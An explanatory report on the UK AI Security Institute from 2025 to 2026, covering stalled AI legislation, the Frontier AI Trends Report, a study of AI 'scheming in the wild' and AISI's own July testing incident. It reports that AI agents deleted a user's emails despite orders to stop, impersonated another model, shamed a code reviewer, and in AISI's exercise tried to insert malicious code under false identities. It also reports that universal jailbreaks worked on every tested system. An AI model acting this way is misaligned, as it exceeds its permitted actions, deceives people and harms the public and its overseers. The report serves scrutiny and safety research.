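The Guardian reported a further delay in June 2025, under the headline *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill*. According to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, the paper this time attributed its main claim to a named minister, Kyle, who planned to introduce a broader bill in the next parliamentary session, covering safety and copyright among other subjects. The paper relied on unnamed sources only for the likely date of the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the session. They thought it could be in May 2026, which meant a delay of at least a year.

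For AISI, adding copyright to the bill meant more opponents and a longer wait. Labour had originally planned a narrow bill, which can pass quickly. Copyright was one of the most bitter disputes in British technology policy, with newspapers and the creative industries campaigning against a proposal to let AI companies train models on protected work. AISI's right to test models is unrelated to whether novelists should be paid for training data, but it would now have to wait for ministers to settle both. Combining the issues made some political sense, because a single bill might offer something to each side. Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025), published in July, concluded that Britain would not have AI legislation "any time soon".

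The law firm was right. The King's Speech came on 13 May 2026, two years after Labour proposed to make AI companies submit to tests. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, noted that the speech's long list of digital measures did not include a standalone AI bill. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) found no plans in the speech for further AI regulation. The closest measure was a Regulating for Growth Bill to support "sandboxes", in which regulators temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses, including AI companies, can try out new products.

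### Powers by way of a cyber bill

The politics changed over the summer of 2026, after AI agents at several organisations, including AISI, did things their operators had not intended. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in September that existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but that the risks would grow. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill rather than reviving the AI bill. The cyber security bill was already before Parliament and concerns the defences of essential services such as hospitals, energy and transport. AISI would supply evidence and expertise for the rules.

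By October Narayan sounded firmer. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London on the 12th, he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The Cabinet Office's press release for the speech, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was more tentative. It said the government would "explore" strengthening the cyber bill to cover loss of control and look at how organisations could report near misses. Narayan also urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, though he had no power to stop them. A few days earlier Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had reported for openDemocracy that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

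Ministers tabled an amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd. In her account, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. She wrote that a developer could count as a critical supplier if a customer such as a power company used its model.

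If Smith is right, this would indirectly give the state some of the leverage that the AI bill had promised, depending on how ministers chose to use it. She objected that Parliament would have about one day to examine the clause. That is a fair complaint whatever the merits of the powers, and it would apply less to a dedicated AI bill. She also argued that Britain depends on foreign models and must avoid deterring the companies that make them. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The higher European figure is consistent with her concern, but Britain had no frontier AI law when those delays occurred, so the 7% must have other causes and does not measure the effect such a law would have.

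Even after the amendment, *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that Britain still "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. They wanted targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. They wrote that AISI still relied on voluntary cooperation, which did not guarantee it access to a model before release or any action if it disagreed with a company about the danger.

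## December 2025 to December 2026: New findings, a testing incident and the struggle for access

At the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had no new legal powers, but it had two years of results from tests on more than 30 models. It had also continued to study how AI affects people, although ministers had narrowed its remit that February. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, covered both kinds of work. Dan Milmo's Guardian article of the same day, *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*, drew on the report and led with the research about people.

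### The survey behind Milmo's headline

The figure comes from a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, meant to be representative of the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These purposes included emotional support, companionship and social interaction, so the headline makes the behaviour sound a little more serious than the survey does. Milmo's "third" was closer to the result than the "over a third" in AISI's own summary. eWEEK's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) used a much stronger word, "therapy", than either.

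The survey measured how common the habit is, but not whether it is harmful. The daily users are probably the ones to worry about, but they made up only 4% of the sample, or about 80 people. To look for signs of dependence, AISI examined a Reddit forum for users of the chatbot service CharacterAI. When the service failed one day in June, posting rose to more than 30 times its usual rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. Some people clearly depend on their chatbots, but those who post on a forum during an outage are likely to be the most attached.

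Milmo's choice of lead was reasonable, since the AI Security Institute put emotional support among the five key findings in its own summary. But the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, started its list with cyber security, where the results matter more for the job ministers had given the institute.

### Hacking, biology and weaker safeguards

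In late 2023 the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of "apprentice-level" cyber tasks, which AISI would expect someone early in a security career to be able to do. By 2025 they managed about 50%. That year AISI tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which usually require at least ten years of experience. Models did far worse on tasks that required many steps in sequence. In one simulated network with nine stages, AISI reported results for the first three, and models rarely got through the second or third.

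AISI now had the biology results that were missing in 2024, when it was still running its uplift studies. It reported that non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for instance, would correspond to about 54% in the AI group, not 94%. Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that someone could carry it out, but AISI found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more did better, though they may have been more motivated.

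Safeguards had improved, but unevenly. For every system it tested, AISI found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. Finding one that bypassed protections against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Other recent systems still failed against basic attacks that anyone could find. The word "easily" in the Guardian's 2024 headlines was therefore now accurate only for some models and subjects.

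On loss of control, models' success rate on simplified versions of the tasks they would need to copy themselves across the internet rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for cases of models deliberately underperforming without being prompted to. It found none, but its monitor could have missed a model that did this without reasoning about it openly.

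In one reassuring result, AISI found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge by almost as much as people who searched the internet themselves. AISI acknowledged that other studies have found otherwise.

As in 2024, AISI did not name the companies or models, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed in 10 minutes. AISI also warned that it might be underestimating models' abilities, because it often lacked the access needed to train them further and did not always give them the best tools.

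### Nearly 700 incidents from X

On 27 March 2026, the Guardian published its next article on AISI-backed research, Robert Booth's *Number of AI chatbots ignoring human instructions increasing, study says*. It reported an AISI-funded study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The headline is slightly inaccurate because the researchers counted incidents, many of them involving coding agents, rather than the number of chatbots that disobey.

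*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for evidence from ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They found about 3.4 million. A cheap language model removed nearly 95% of these, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how convincingly they showed an AI system pursuing aims its user did not want, or hiding what it was doing. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

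In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent that had failed to start a different model pretended to be that model for seven hours. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. After a volunteer rejected an agent's code for matplotlib, a widely used open-source software project, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him.

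The scoring was careful for a project of this size. On a trial set of 52 posts, Claude agreed with the researchers' consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other, although Claude was also judging incidents that involved Claude. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5, a grade for posts with only partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A screenshot can be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions. TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) wrongly called the incidents "AI misuse", a term for what people do with a model.

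The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The researchers checked whether people were simply talking more about the subject. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion cannot easily explain the whole increase.

Greater use of agents could explain the rise in incidents. Several agent products came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework that appears in some of the incidents. If five times as many people gave agents access to their files and inboxes, incidents would rise fivefold even if each agent behaved as before. Users may also have learned to post better evidence, so more posts would have met the threshold. Separating these explanations would require the total number of sessions in which an agent could have misbehaved, which only the companies have. Shaffer Shane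 and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count because many people who encounter such behaviour may not report it. The study is good evidence that such incidents happen outside the laboratory, but weak evidence of how quickly they are becoming more common.

### The April test and the July incident

The best evidence for the events that follow comes from AISI, the government and outlets other than the Guardian, though the Guardian may well have covered them too.

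In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. It was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought the length of cyber task that models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new, faster trend.

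Three months later, AISI's own testing went wrong. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a cyber exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

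Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs, out of 122 in total. It took part in only 43, so this was about one in five of its runs. The other run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for two of the actions. The Mythos 5 figure should not be treated as the model's normal rate of bad behaviour, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

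No agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it often did to find out the most a model could do. Some instructions also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task as intended. This only partly explains the behaviour, because Scientific American pointed out that in some runs the agents overstepped even when they could have completed the task properly. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the behaviour stems from an older problem in machine learning. On that view, an agent can do damage without an agenda of its own if it has a broad goal and a way to reach the real world. AISI could not say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

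AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not pick it up until 28 July. Staff then stopped everything within about an hour. AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks.

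AISI was less convincing when it called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" in a "controlled evaluation". An evaluation that reaches members of the public without their knowledge is not well controlled, and in at least one case a stranger's caution made up for a failure of AISI's safeguards. AISI also described itself in the report as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". That may be true, but the British government set up the institute because it did not want AI companies to assess their own safety. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and the two were still deciding the review's scope.

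### Models held back

AISI continued to work with the companies after the incident, but its access to their models soon came into question. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without testing by AISI. The White House asked American companies to withhold models from the institute, then reversed that request in October. The timing alone does not show whether Anthropic's decision was related to the request or to what its earlier model had done in July.

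Either event alone would have exposed the weakness of the voluntary agreement of 2023. Anthropic could go ahead without anyone's permission, and a foreign government could interrupt a British public body's work with an informal request to companies in its own country. The reversal restored the earlier arrangement but did not make it more secure, because the White House could repeat its request.

In November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argued that AISI's way of working had been "under threat" because the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. It also called the institute "highly effective" and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, producing testing tools that safety organisations around the world have adopted, and attracting talented people to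 government for less than companies would pay. Similar bodies now exist in ten other countries.

This is a strong defence of AISI's expertise, and probably the best reason not to replace cooperation with confrontation. Few governments could have run the July exercise, because few have developers willing to switch off a model's protections for them. AISI made a similar case in its review of 2025, arguing that its figures showed why the state needed this capacity in-house. But finding vulnerabilities does not ensure that companies fix them, and although imitation abroad shows that other governments liked the idea, it does not show that the idea works.

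In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but described its position as delicate as calls for regulation grew louder. AISI's access depends on trust, which is easier to keep when the tester is discreet. The public cannot see which companies' models did badly in the Trends Report, and AISI investigated its own failure in July before any outsider did. AISI could face more scrutiny without dangerous details being published. For example, Parliament could ask which major releases it had missed and whether companies had acted on its findings.

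A legal right to test models before release would help with the first problem, but it would not cover harm that occurs before then. AISI concluded from the summer's incidents that capable agents may cause harm while developers are still using them internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed controls on internal use and independent checks on companies' safety claims as gaps separate from access to models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had also come to think that testing was not enough. In an interview with Fortune, relayed by Stan (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, he said that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences.

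### The letter to Burnham

AISI's two directors raised their concerns with Andy Burnham, the prime minister, in a letter dated 29 November (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

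Burnham appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee the next day. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and he wanted a G20 deal in 2027. Downing Street published the AI Security Institute (2026) letter about ten minutes after its press release on his remarks, so it probably meant the two to support each other. AISI is part of the government, not an independent watchdog rebuking it, and its warning helped the prime minister make his case. That doesn't make the warning less sincere or accurate. Barker (2026) took up the harder question in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* and expected 2027 to be hugely important for AI regulation.
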